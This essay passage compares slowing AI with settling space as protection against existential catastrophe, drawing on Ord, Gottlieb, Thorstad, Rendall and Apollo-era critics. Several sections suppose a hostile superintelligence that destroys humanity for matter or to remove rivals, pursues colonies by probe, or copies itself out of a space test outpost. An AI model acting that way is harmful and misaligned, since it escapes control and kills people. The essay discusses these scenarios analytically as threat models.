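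Frontier AI now needs huge data centres, which are easy to see, but many people want it. Nielsen observes that small teams can often outperform a frontier system a few years after it appears. A slowdown would therefore be easiest while only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems, and it would delay those systems for a limited time. In much of synthetic biology, so many laboratories have the necessary skills that defences help more than restrictions. Defence benefits from having many possible funders, because a good vaccine project needs only one. If twenty independent funders each had a 10 percent chance of supporting a project, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one did.

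### When one technology depends on another

Slowing AI could also slow the vaccines and software defences that it might help to build. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10 percent and the risk from engineered pandemics at 3.3 percent. If a delay cut the risk from AI to 9 percent, humanity's overall chances would improve unless the delay also raised the pandemic risk above 4.4 percent, an increase of about a third. A short delay seems unlikely to do that, because air filters, masks, sewage monitoring and much DNA screening don't need frontier AI. It is more plausible over a delay of decades. This comparison leaves out ordinary medicine, because many people can die for lack of a cure without any change in the risk of extinction.

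Faster AI development doesn't automatically produce better defences. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank IFP, warns that too few projects use AI to build technologies that favour defence over offence. That work needs funding, which governments could provide whether or not they slowed the most powerful AI systems.

A regulator could compromise by slowing only the dangerous kinds of AI. Buterin, for example, prefers AI that works as a tool under close human direction to AI that acts on its own. But his emergency brake could not treat the two differently. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The same permit would cover every chip, so nobody could keep a vaccine laboratory's machines running while switching off a company training a superintelligence. This makes cheating harder, but it would also restrict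 protective research. Researchers could still use consumer hardware, which would be exempt, but they would have much less computing power than before. That may be acceptable for a year or two, but it would be a very bad permanent policy.

Space and AI are now closely tied financially. SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, so the same firm builds Starship and trains large AI models. Most of the satellites SpaceX wants to launch would serve as AI data centres, so a severe limit on AI computing could remove the main source of demand for its launches. Rockets would then fly less often, and each flight to the Moon or Mars might cost more.

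The technical dependence of space projects on AI is much weaker for now. A smarter chatbot won't solve the problem of refuelling SpaceX's Moon lander in orbit. But if Beckstead was right that only machines able to do nearly all human work could build a self-sufficient settlement, slowing AI by ten years could delay that settlement by about as long. That delay would make humanity less safe only if the settlement would have prevented an existential catastrophe during those years.

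AI depends on space technology much less than the reverse. AI companies run their large data centres on the ground, and most orbital ones are only planned. Slowing Starship would therefore do little to slow AI or give people more time to make it safe.

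## The case for present problems before distant ambitions

Some critics would slow both AI and space settlement to free resources for present problems, rather than to prevent extinction. Hundreds of millions of people now suffer from poverty, disease and the effects of climate change, and money, skilled labour and political attention are limited. That suffering is already happening, whereas a city on Mars or a safe superintelligence may never exist. The critics add that grand visions of the future help their promoters by attracting investment and making complaints about wages or pollution look petty.

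### The dispute over Apollo

Americans argued throughout the 1960s about whether present problems should come before space exploration. In 1964 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni published *The Moon-Doggle*, a play on "boondoggle", meaning a wasteful public project. He opposed spending some $20 billion on a crewed Moon landing. According to Kirkus Reviews' 1964 review of the book, he thought the programme took scientists away from more urgent work and left unskilled people unemployed, so it failed even as a way of creating jobs. His main remedy was to slow the programme down. According to The Space Review's *Coping with the closing*, he also complained that NASA was helping the Air Force to militarise space and that a crewed landing had little value in itself.

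Senator William Fulbright had made a similar case the year before. He called the programme an "Olympic lunar race" and said the nation's prestige would never exceed its ability to house and transport its people, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. In *A Case for Cutting NASA's Budget*, the physicist Lapp wanted to save $3 billion a year on whatever came after Apollo and spend it on poor city districts. Just before Apollo 11 launched, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led a march to the launch site. He said he objected to the country's priorities, not to the launch itself.

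The best-known answer came from Ernst Stuhlinger, a senior scientist at NASA. Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, had asked him how he could propose spending billions of dollars on a voyage to Mars while children were starving. Stuhlinger (1970), in *Why Explore Space?*, replied with a story about a German count who gave much of his income to the poor during a plague. The count also supported a man who ground lenses, and the townspeople complained that the count was wasting money on a hobby. The work led to the microscope, which Stuhlinger thought did more against disease than anything the count could have given away. Stuhlinger calls the story "supposedly true", but even if it is, he picked a success, and a fair test would also include the hobbies that rich patrons funded without any useful result.

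He also doubted that cutting NASA's budget would feed anyone. The space program took about $3.2 billion, or 1.6 percent of a federal budget of roughly $200 billion, and cost a taxpayer with an income of $10,000 about $30 a year. If Congress refused NASA the money, the government would not collect it unless another department had won approval for an increase. Hungry children would get more only if the responsible department asked for more aid and Congress agreed. Stuhlinger said he would gladly pay higher taxes for that.

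His best example of a practical benefit was the satellite that monitors crops, soil and rainfall, which he expected to add billions of dollars a year to the world's harvests. But such satellites orbit the Earth, and Etzioni did not object to them. In *Obama's space*, Etzioni (2008) claimed that events had supported his book's argument, because the greatest benefits, such as weather satellites, had all come from "near space". He also thought that uncrewed craft had proved cheaper and safer.

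The two men disagreed mainly about whether to send people to the Moon and Mars. Stuhlinger argued that engineers often make more progress by pursuing a hard, inspiring goal than by attacking a practical problem directly, and he counted about a thousand inventions a year that spread from the space programme to everyday use. Neither man could say what the same engineers would have invented if they had spent the money on farming or medicine, which one would need to know to judge whether that was a good return.

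Public opinion doesn't settle whether present problems should come first. Support for sending people to explore the Moon rose above 50 percent only once during the Apollo years, in October 1965, according to *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon*. Polls in Nextgov's *Moondoggle* (2012) show that the share of Americans who thought the landing had been worth it rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 77 percent in 1989, long after they had stopped paying for it.

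### Whether the money would reach anyone else

Stuhlinger's point about budgets is stronger than his story about the count, but it doesn't rule out a cut to spaceflight. If a dollar of aid does 20 times as much good as a dollar of crewed spaceflight, a cut breaks even when a twentieth of the money ends up as aid. It does twice as much good as the spaceflight would have done if a tenth becomes aid, but only a fifth as much if a hundredth does. These numbers are invented, and the calculation understates the benefits of a cut because it treats the rest of the money as wasted, when taxpayers would keep some of it. A cut could therefore be worthwhile even if very little of the money reached the poor.

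It also matters whose money is spent. Legislatures set public space budgets, so voters could in principle choose clinics over a Moon base, though the sums per person are small. NASA's lunar cargo contract averages at most $1 billion a year, or about $3 per American.

AI companies and their investors pay for data centres because they expect a profit. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute founded by computer scientist Timnit Gebru, puts the price of AGI at $7 trillion, a figure it attributes to OpenAI head Sam Altman. Spread over ten years, that would be 700 times the yearly value of the cargo contract. But a law that stopped companies from spending this money on AI would give poor countries no claim to it. Most of it would go into other investments unless a government taxed it.

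The trade-off is most direct for donations. A foundation that pays for research on AI catastrophes could give the same grant to a malaria programme next year. The objection therefore has more force against donors who worry about extinction than against Musk, whose company would not spend its money on health programmes if nobody wanted to go to Mars.

Etzioni's complaint about scientists still applies when the money is private. An engineer who designs Moon landers can't design irrigation systems at the same time. If slower AI development made electricity or skilled programmers cheaper, hospitals and farms could afford more of them. It is much less clear how much the poorest people would gain. A specialist in training language models may have little to offer a village clinic, just as Apollo had few jobs for unskilled workers.

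### Critics of both ambitions

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats AI and space settlement as parts of one project, which he calls in his subtitle "Silicon Valley's Crusade to Control the Fate of Humanity". He says that "We aren't leaving Earth", a line the astronomer Ćirković mocks in *We the Living* (2026). If Becker is right that settlements won't work, money spent on them buys no safety, and the promise of a second home may make damage to Earth seem less serious.

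Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres also see a single outlook behind the ambitions to build AGI and settle space. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL from the initials of seven movements. These include transhumanism, which favours enhancing people with technology; cosmism, which looks forward to humanity's spread through space; and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the moral outlook behind much of the race to AGI goes back to Anglo-American eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who has children. In their view, promises to benefit all humanity help companies gather power and avoid responsibility for the people they harm now.

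The writer Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. An idea's ancestry is weak evidence about whether it is true. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but statistical methods are still valid. Ćirković (2022) similarly complains in *The nutshell kings* that critics of space settlement rely on guilt by association when they link it to colonialism. History can still be a reason to ask who will bear the burdens of a grand plan and to check its promoters' claims more carefully.

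Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, against a list of what it should do. Nobody can write such a list for a system meant to do everything, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. They therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

Together with Etzioni's preference for satellites over astronauts, this amounts to a programme for slowing general-purpose AI and crewed spaceflight while continuing the work that already helps people. It would keep weather satellites and specialised AI for modelling proteins, which is useful in drug research. People can support this programme without believing in a risk of extinction. If someone proved that superintelligence would never kill anyone, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their main reason for a ban,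 but people who fear mass unemployment, or a few companies with enormous power, would still want to go slowly.

Concern for people alive today can also favour speed. Bostrom starts from that concern and often supports developing AI quickly, because he expects superintelligence to cure the diseases that are killing people now. He and these critics disagree mostly about whether such cures will come and who would get them.

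### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think warnings about AI do harm if they concern the wrong danger. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this sentence and disputes it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues on behalf of poorer countries that rich countries' fear of extinction draws still more capital into the digital economy while people elsewhere bear the costs. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered even before today's language models.

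*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps and finds them doubtful. In one version, this talk increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may have caused the worry about extinction. Companies also have reason to pay attention to immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

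Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated various outcomes on measures including how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within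 ten years and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 points in June, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The June rise could easily have been chance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In June, participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

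One result did look like distraction. In May, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger June experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, while a parliament that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself is more careful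 than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

People who want to slow AI because they fear extinction may be more persuasive if they talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people.

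### Preventing catastrophe for the living

Someone who cares only about people alive today may still want governments to spend heavily on preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates of three risks over a hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The nuclear estimate includes wars from which humanity could recover. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent risk of at least one. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85 percent a decade.

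They assume that each of these events would kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. On that assumption, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so removing a tenth of this risk would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in all. If Ord's estimates were ten times too high, it would still be worth $340 billion.

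Shulman and Thornley admit that the AI estimate is the most speculative of the three. Nearly half of the total comes from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, which already exist, so that share remains even if a critic rejects the AI estimate.

A programme that passes this test may still not be the best use of the money. It passes if it saves American lives for less than $10 million each, while a health programme in a poor country might save a life for $10,000. Prevention could match that if spending $50 billion lowered the risk of a catastrophe killing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 5 million lives. But nobody could be sure that the $50 billion had made any difference, whereas doctors can count the patients they cure.

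The argument supports AI safety much more strongly than space settlement. Shulman and Thornley say that refuges to help civilisation recover would do little for the present generation, and that governments should fund them only as far as today's citizens are willing to pay. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would be an extraordinarily expensive refuge.

### Which humanity would benefit

Becker quotes the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, who asks who would be included in a "backup" of humanity. Ćirković finds such questions absurd. He writes that when doctors were eradicating smallpox in Somalia and West Bengal, nobody in Chicago asked which humanity they were saving. He adds that people in a shipwreck don't ask whom the lifeboat is for, and he thinks it more natural to find out first whether a settlement would work as a refuge. He also points out that the critics say "we" when they mean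 everyone, as Becker does when he writes about not leaving Earth.

Ćirković is right that a plan can be for humanity as a whole, since a large enough asteroid would kill people of every nation and class. But eradicating smallpox protected everyone, while a settlement on Mars would leave about 8 billion people on Earth as exposed to asteroids as before. He replies that an advanced settlement could help survivors if a disaster left them living as hunter-gatherers. That would be a real benefit, but only if the settlement could spare the ships and supplies.

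He also argues that people gain from great projects they take no part in. He never expects to dance with the Bolshoi Ballet but is happy to enjoy it from a distance. Many people feel the same way about astronauts. But a ballet company that wanted billions in public money would have to explain why funding it should come before feeding hungry children, and Sister Mary Jucunda asked NASA for the same explanation.

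## Whether settlements in space would protect humanity

As long as everyone lives on Earth, a single disaster could kill everyone. A community elsewhere that needed nothing from Earth might survive it. Elon Musk has long given this as his reason for wanting to settle Mars, and he has compared a colony there to a backup of a hard drive. According to Fortune (2026), he said at Davos in January that people should assume consciousness is extremely rare, perhaps unique to humans, and do everything possible to keep it from dying out.

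### From a backup to a duty

In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb (2019) responds to a fellow philosopher, Ian Stoner, who argued that people ought not to colonise Mars because they would damage an object of great scientific interest. Gottlieb grants that people have some obligation to avoid such damage. But he imagines a newly found pyramid that contains the best hope of a cure for cancer, which nobody can reach without destroying the pyramid. He thinks people should plainly go ahead, and he argues that the better chance of survival that space settlement would give humanity also outweighs the loss to science.

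This shows at most that colonising Mars is permissible. Gottlieb sketches a further argument that it is a duty. People ought to ensure humanity's long-term survival, so they ought to carry out the feasible projects that make survival most likely, and colonising Mars is one of those projects.

Gottlieb admits that his sketch still needs an account of why people must prevent extinction, a check for conflicting obligations, and a full comparison with other projects, such as reducing nuclear stockpiles. It also needs a reason why the duty falls on people now. On this last point, he compares settlement to health insurance, which people have to buy before they fall seriously ill. The analogy is fair, but the case for settlement also depends on how much it costs and which risks it wouldn't protect against.

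### How much a second world would help

In a later paper, *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (2022), Gottlieb reasons that a catastrophe can end humanity only if it reaches every separate "pocket" of people. A new pocket therefore helps to the extent that a disaster in one pocket does not cause a disaster in another.

Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, and the risk from AI at 1 in 10. If a second self-sufficient world already existed and faced the same total risk as Earth, and the two worlds' fates were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1/6 × 1/6, or about 2.8 percent.

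Now suppose that an AI that destroyed one world would always reach the other. The AI risk stays at 10 percent. All other risks together come to about 7.4 percent for each world, since 0.9 × (1 − 0.074) is 5/6, and they end humanity only if they strike both. The chance of losing everything is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.074² = 0.105,

or about 10.5 percent, and AI accounts for nearly all of it. A third world would remove less than half a percentage point more.

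| Dangers that would reach both worlds | Chance of losing both |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| AI | 10.5% |
| AI and engineered pandemics | 13.2% |
| Everything except natural disasters | 16.66% |
| One world only, for comparison | 16.67% |

Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* places near-term settlements towards the bottom of this table. He agrees that they would greatly reduce natural risks, because an asteroid or supervolcano is very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But on Ord's estimates, natural risks make up less than a thousandth of the total. Thorstad thinks that people who had designed a pandemic to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars too.

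He may be too pessimistic about accidental outbreaks. The voyage to Mars takes about six months, long enough for most infections to become apparent. The Moon is a worse refuge from disease because it is only two days away and SpaceX could launch there every ten days. Schneid (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Postpones Mars Plans in Favor of Building “Moon City”* that Musk gave these same figures as reasons to build a Moon city first.

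The table's figures are for a colony as robust as Earth. If the colony had a 50 percent chance of failing independently of Earth during the century, the figure in the AI row would rise from 10.5 to 13.3 percent. A base that depended on supplies from Earth would provide no protection, because its people would die soon after the people on Earth did.

### What independence would take

In a 2017 paper, Musk estimated that a self-sustaining Martian city would need at least a million people and take 40 to 100 years to build, according to Fortune (2017). His ships would carry about 100 people each, so a million settlers would need 10,000 voyages. Earth and Mars line up every 26 months, so meeting that timeline would mean sending about 220 to 540 ships each time.

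Gottlieb also uses a million people as his target. One study he cites puts the minimum at 110, but a group that small could easily die out through infertility, inbreeding or an accident that destroyed vital machinery. He also cites a study by Cannon and Britt, which estimates that a colony of a million would need at least 100 years to become self-sufficient in food. The settlers would live on plants, insects and meat grown from cells, and they would need about 14,500 kilometres of underground farming tunnels, or roughly 14 metres per person.

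A lasting colony also needs children, and nobody yet knows whether people can reliably reproduce in reduced gravity. Gottlieb suggests that if they can't, "reproduction centres" could orbit Mars and spin to imitate Earth's gravity. He presumes that a society able to build a Martian colony could build these too. That may be true of a society on Earth, but the colony would have to maintain and replace the stations by itself.

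Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's *A City on Mars* (2023), a sceptical book about space settlement, rejects the argument that space could save humanity from a near-term calamity. The National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for settlement, published a reply by one of its members, Skran's *Critique of “A City on Mars” and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (2024). Skran calls the near-term argument a straw man. He knows of nobody except Musk who seriously proposes a short-term backup for humanity, and he thinks even Musk almost certainly doesn't believe his own numbers.

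Skran's own timetable is much slower. He wants a self-sustaining economy in low Earth orbit within ten years and another reaching to the Moon over the following fifty. Settlements that still depend on Earth would come next, and a self-supporting civilisation hundreds of years later. He writes that humanity's chances of survival would "materially improve" only at that last stage. He and the Weinersmiths agree that settlement won't protect anyone soon, but they draw opposite conclusions about what to do now.

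Musk's record is also a reason to be cautious about short estimates. In 2016 he thought the first people might leave for Mars in 2024, but in 2026 he still expected the first departures to be years away. Schneid notes that Musk thought a self-sustaining colony was possible within 30 years in September 2025, five months before he made the Moon his first priority.

### Whether a superintelligence would stop at Earth

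In 2012, Musk told Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, that Mars would offer an escape from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there, according to a *New York Times* account retold by Gizmodo. Musk reportedly had no answer and soon afterwards invested in DeepMind.

Ord thinks that the risk from unaligned AI is almost completely correlated across planets, so an AI that destroyed one would probably destroy them all. Matthew Rendall disagrees in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), pointing out that an AI can spread by radio only if somebody receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and might refuse all contact. They might use a superintelligence of their own to keep others out, or give up modern technology. Humanity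 would still have a long future even if only a few settlements lasted.

Having more settlements makes it much more likely that at least one survives, if their fates are independent. If ten settlements each had a 10 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 65 percent. But a single superintelligence searching for all ten would probably find either most of them or none, so the chance could be much closer to 10 percent.

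A reader of Rendall's essay objected that an AI wouldn't need anyone to receive it, because it could send an automated probe. Building a probe is far easier than moving a human colony, and existing spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that defenders would have time to see an attack coming. The reader replied that the same question about motives arises on Earth, since an AI with no reason to attack a distant colony might have no reason to kill the isolated Sentinelese islanders either.

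An AI that killed everyone on Earth would probably threaten a space colony too, because its reason for killing them, such as wanting all available matter or removing possible rivals, would also apply there. A colony would have a better chance if people had died as a side effect of something the AI did to Earth. Even then, the colony would have to be truly isolated, and a young settlement would depend on Earth for software, spare parts and food.

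Replying to Thorstad's claim that settlement is unlikely to end the present period of high risk, Rendall makes a reasonable case that it could do so eventually. But it would have to do so fairly soon for reducing risk now to be worth much more. In one of Thorstad's examples, humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction each century during the dangerous period and 0.1 percent afterwards. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life at today's level. If it lasts twenty, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity would have only about a 1 percent chance of reaching safety. Ćirković points out that settlements light years apart could have years of warning before a disaster arrived. Thorstad replies that settlements that far apart are many millennia away.

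### Whether AI should wait for a settlement

It might be prudent to settle a second world as insurance before building superintelligence, but settlement would probably take decades longer. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while a century of work on Martian food would end in the 2120s at the earliest. HackerNoon's *Why Humanity's Slow Space Progress Lags AI* describes the same gap. It also suggests testing AI under controlled conditions in space outposts, but that would be safe only if the system could not send a copy of itself to Earth.

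Delaying AI until a space settlement exists could also prolong humanity's exposure to other existential risks. Suppose that AI carries a 10 percent risk whenever it arrives, and that a successful AI would end all other existential risks. Developing it now would give humanity a 90 percent chance of survival. If humanity instead waited a century for a settlement, it would first have to survive a 7.4 percent risk from other causes without a backup, and then face AI with people on two worlds. The wait would improve humanity's chances only if the colony had a better than 72 percent chance of surviving an AI that destroyed Earth. If AI would do nothing about the other dangers, humanity would face them whether or not it waited, so even a small chance that the colony survived would favour waiting.

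Another century of research might also make AI safer, but researchers could do that work whether or not anyone was building a city on Mars. And if Beckstead was right that only machines able to do nearly all human work could build such a city, people who insisted on settling Mars before developing those machines might wait forever.

### Whether to start now

In *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, the philosopher Schwartz (2020) accepts that humanity has a duty in principle to settle space to survive. He defends this duty against the objection that people can't owe anything to future individuals whose existence depends on present choices. But he doesn't think the duty is urgent, because settlements won't be an effective way to survive for the foreseeable future. He thinks scientific exploration should come first.

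Schwartz also worries that settlers and their descendants could be exploited, and he would forbid settlement if it reduced people's freedom to decide whether to have children. This is a serious problem for a colony meant as a backup for humanity, because a small colony must replace every generation and its leaders could be tempted to treat pregnancy as a duty.

Skran argues for pushing hard to settle space now because nobody knows how long humanity will remain able to do so. If that period is very short, everyone is lost whatever people do, and if it is very long, a slow approach will also succeed, so effort now matters for the cases in between. He says the opportunity could end through war, natural disaster or a loss of interest in large projects.

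Skran's reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is a constant 0.1 percent a year, and an early push would complete the settlement in 100 years instead of 150. The push would matter only if the catastrophe came between years 100 and 150, which has a chance of about 4.4 percent. If AI made up the same share of the danger as in Ord's estimates, and an AI catastrophe would reach both worlds, the benefit would be a little under 2 percentage points. That would still be a very large gain, but it assumes that work today would save fifty years, and better robots might let people who started later catch up. Skran also leaves out what the same money and engineers could do to prevent catastrophes on Earth.

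### Refuges on Earth

Some of the protection might be available much more cheaply on Earth. Stoner joked that the dinosaurs needed blankets, not a space programme, to survive the asteroid. Earth after a large impact would still have breathable air and normal gravity, and Mars has neither. Baum and colleagues, whom Gottlieb quotes, also favour refuges on Earth over refuges in space, mainly because they would cost less.

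Gottlieb replies that bunkers can't protect people from some dangers, such as the largest asteroids, and that distance makes Mars safer from pandemics. His 2019 paper describes the alternative to Mars as a huge network of bunkers with supplies for thousands of years. That seems excessive for many disasters. After a nuclear war, for example, most of the smoke would probably clear within a decade or so, and survivors could then start farming outside.

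Refuges could be worthwhile even if they protected humanity less well than a second planet would. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they would save humanity from a third of the non-AI disasters that would otherwise kill everyone. In the earlier example, they would lower the total risk from 16.7 to 14.4 percent, more than a third of the reduction from a second world. People could also build refuges within years, in time to help against this century's dangers. Refuges would offer little protection from a hostile AI, but a colony might not offer much either.

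Falling launch costs could narrow the difference in price. Gottlieb notes that by 2018 SpaceX's Falcon 9 had cut the cost of reaching low orbit by a factor of twenty, to $2,720 per kilogram. At that price, launching a million people at one tonne each, including body weight, would cost about $2.7 trillion. At SpaceX's long-term aim of $10 per kilogram, it would cost $10 billion. But reaching low orbit is only the first stage of the journey, and most of the expense would come from building somewhere to live.

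### Why societies put off this kind of protection

A settlement's value as a backup depends entirely on how much worse it is for a disaster to kill everyone than to kill nearly everyone. Many people don't consider that difference especially important. Gottlieb cites a study by Schubert and colleagues, who asked people in Britain and the United States to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills them all. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, but only about 23.5 percent of those who did thought more was lost between the second and third outcomes than between the first and second.

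People also give less weight to lives in the distant future. In one telephone survey, respondents treated saving 45 lives a century from now as no better than saving one now. Another study found ratios as high as 243 to 1. But the ratio depends heavily on how the question is worded. When a researcher asked people to supply the number themselves instead of choosing between two programmes, the median ratio was only 3.2 to 1.

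Governments also have political reasons to avoid paying for settlements. The United States has less than a twentieth of the world's population, so most of the benefit from any protection it paid for would go to people elsewhere, and other governments would prefer to let it pay. Each generation also has a reason to leave the work to the next, and future people cannot vote or bargain. Gottlieb thinks these problems are worse for settlement than for climate policy, because climate change already hurts people and acting on it would benefit their grandchildren.

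He considers Apollo a poor counterexample because Americans were trying to beat a rival they already feared. NASA's share of federal spending fell from 4.4 percent in 1966 to 0.5 percent in 2018. Promoting settlement for its short-term benefits may not work either. A company might pay to mine helium on the Moon as fuel for fusion reactors, but it would need only a small outpost and would have little reason to pay for a city.

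Gottlieb explains well why people neglect distant benefits, but he assumes that space settlement deserves the money. Someone who cared deeply about future generations could still refuse to pay for settling Mars because other precautions seemed better. Gottlieb supports proposals for citizens' assemblies, or even a second legislative chamber, to represent people not yet born, but such a body might well decide to fund vaccines or AI safety instead.

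## Whether expansion into space should wait

A settlement can serve as a backup for humanity only if it needs nothing from Earth, and Earth would then have little power over it. Several writers think this independence makes expansion dangerous. They want to delay settlements that could spread beyond anyone's control, at least until people have worked out how to govern them. They don't object to satellites or telescopes.

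### Strangers with powerful weapons

Émile Torres, one of the two critics who coined the acronym TESCREAL, argued in a 2018 paper that settling space would probably lead to catastrophic wars. In a summary for the magazine Nautilus that year, Torres wrote that settlers on different worlds would adapt to different conditions, modify their own bodies and brains, and develop their own languages, religions and governments. In time they would become separate species that could hardly guess each other's intentions, and some might doubt that the others could feel pain.

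Such neighbours could end up at war even if all of them wanted peace. A settlement that can't trust its neighbour arms itself as a precaution. The neighbour can't tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both gain a reason to strike first. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Within a country, people escape it by giving a monopoly of force to a government, which the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks no Leviathan could police settlements around different stars, because they would be too far apart. The star Gliese 581 is 20.4 light years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to get there, and a report sent on arrival would take another 20 to come back.

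Countries also keep the peace by threatening retaliation. Torres expects this to fail too, because among billions of species a victim might never learn who had attacked it, and because a single successful attack could destroy a civilisation. The paper's conclusion about settlement is "the longer the delay, the better", a line the philosopher John Danaher quotes in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

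The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres's paper, reaches a similar conclusion in his book *Dark Skies* (2020), but he sees danger much nearer to Earth. According to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022), Deudney welcomes space science, protection against asteroids, and satellites that monitor arms treaties and the environment, but opposes colonies, asteroid mining and large structures in space. Technology for deflecting asteroids can also be used to steer one towards Earth. He also fears that a world government on Earth would become more repressive once it had rivals on other planets. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, he thinks settlement would make AI more dangerous as well, because Earth couldn't stop a colony from building an unsafe system. A critic in The Space Review reports that Deudney would rule settlement out, or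 put it off for at least several centuries.

### Whether distant neighbours would fight

Danaher suspects that distance would make war less likely. In Hobbes's account, people fight over scarce things that they can all reach, whereas settlements 200 light years apart would share nothing worth fighting for. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, his reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that attackers would arrive after a very long voyage, while the defenders would know the area better and have all their forces at hand. The defenders could also destroy whatever the attackers had come for, and billions of other stars would be undefended.

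These are good reasons to doubt that anyone would fight for plunder. They apply less to wars that begin in fear, because a settlement that expects an attack may strike first even if its neighbour has nothing it wants. Ćirković also argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, so digital beings that reproduced by copying themselves would mostly lose it. But the security dilemma doesn't require aggressive instincts, so it could arise even between two cautious machines.

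Ćirković is more convincing about the weapons. Torres's paper mentions some that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take at least tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. But an attacker could kill the people around a star without moving the star.

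A common government looks possible inside the Solar System. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, borrows an estimate based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires: a government can hold together if messages take no more than about three months to arrive and an army no more than about six. Even with ships close to the speed of light, that limits a state to a radius of about six light months. Mars is well within this limit, but the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away.

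Crawford points out that a signal takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto, whereas a message from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, when Americans wrote their constitution. He proposes that every colony join an interplanetary federation when it is founded, as new states joined the Union. This would give Earth less reason to fear the settlers and protect them from local tyrants.

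But fast communication wouldn't guarantee that colonists obeyed. Troops bound for Mars would face the same long voyage and infrequent launch dates as settlers, so a federation would depend heavily on the colonists' consent. Crawford concedes that Americans already felt they were one people before they united, and that they later fought a civil war.

Gottlieb answers Deudney's point about asteroids by noting that bases across the Solar System could also deflect natural ones sooner, so the total risk with settlement should be compared with the total risk without it. That comparison may favour Deudney. Ćirković cites a traditional estimate of about one in 100 million a year for an impact that would wipe out humanity. If settlement created a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a deliberate impact on that scale, it would add a hundred times as much risk as perfect protection against natural impacts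 could remove.

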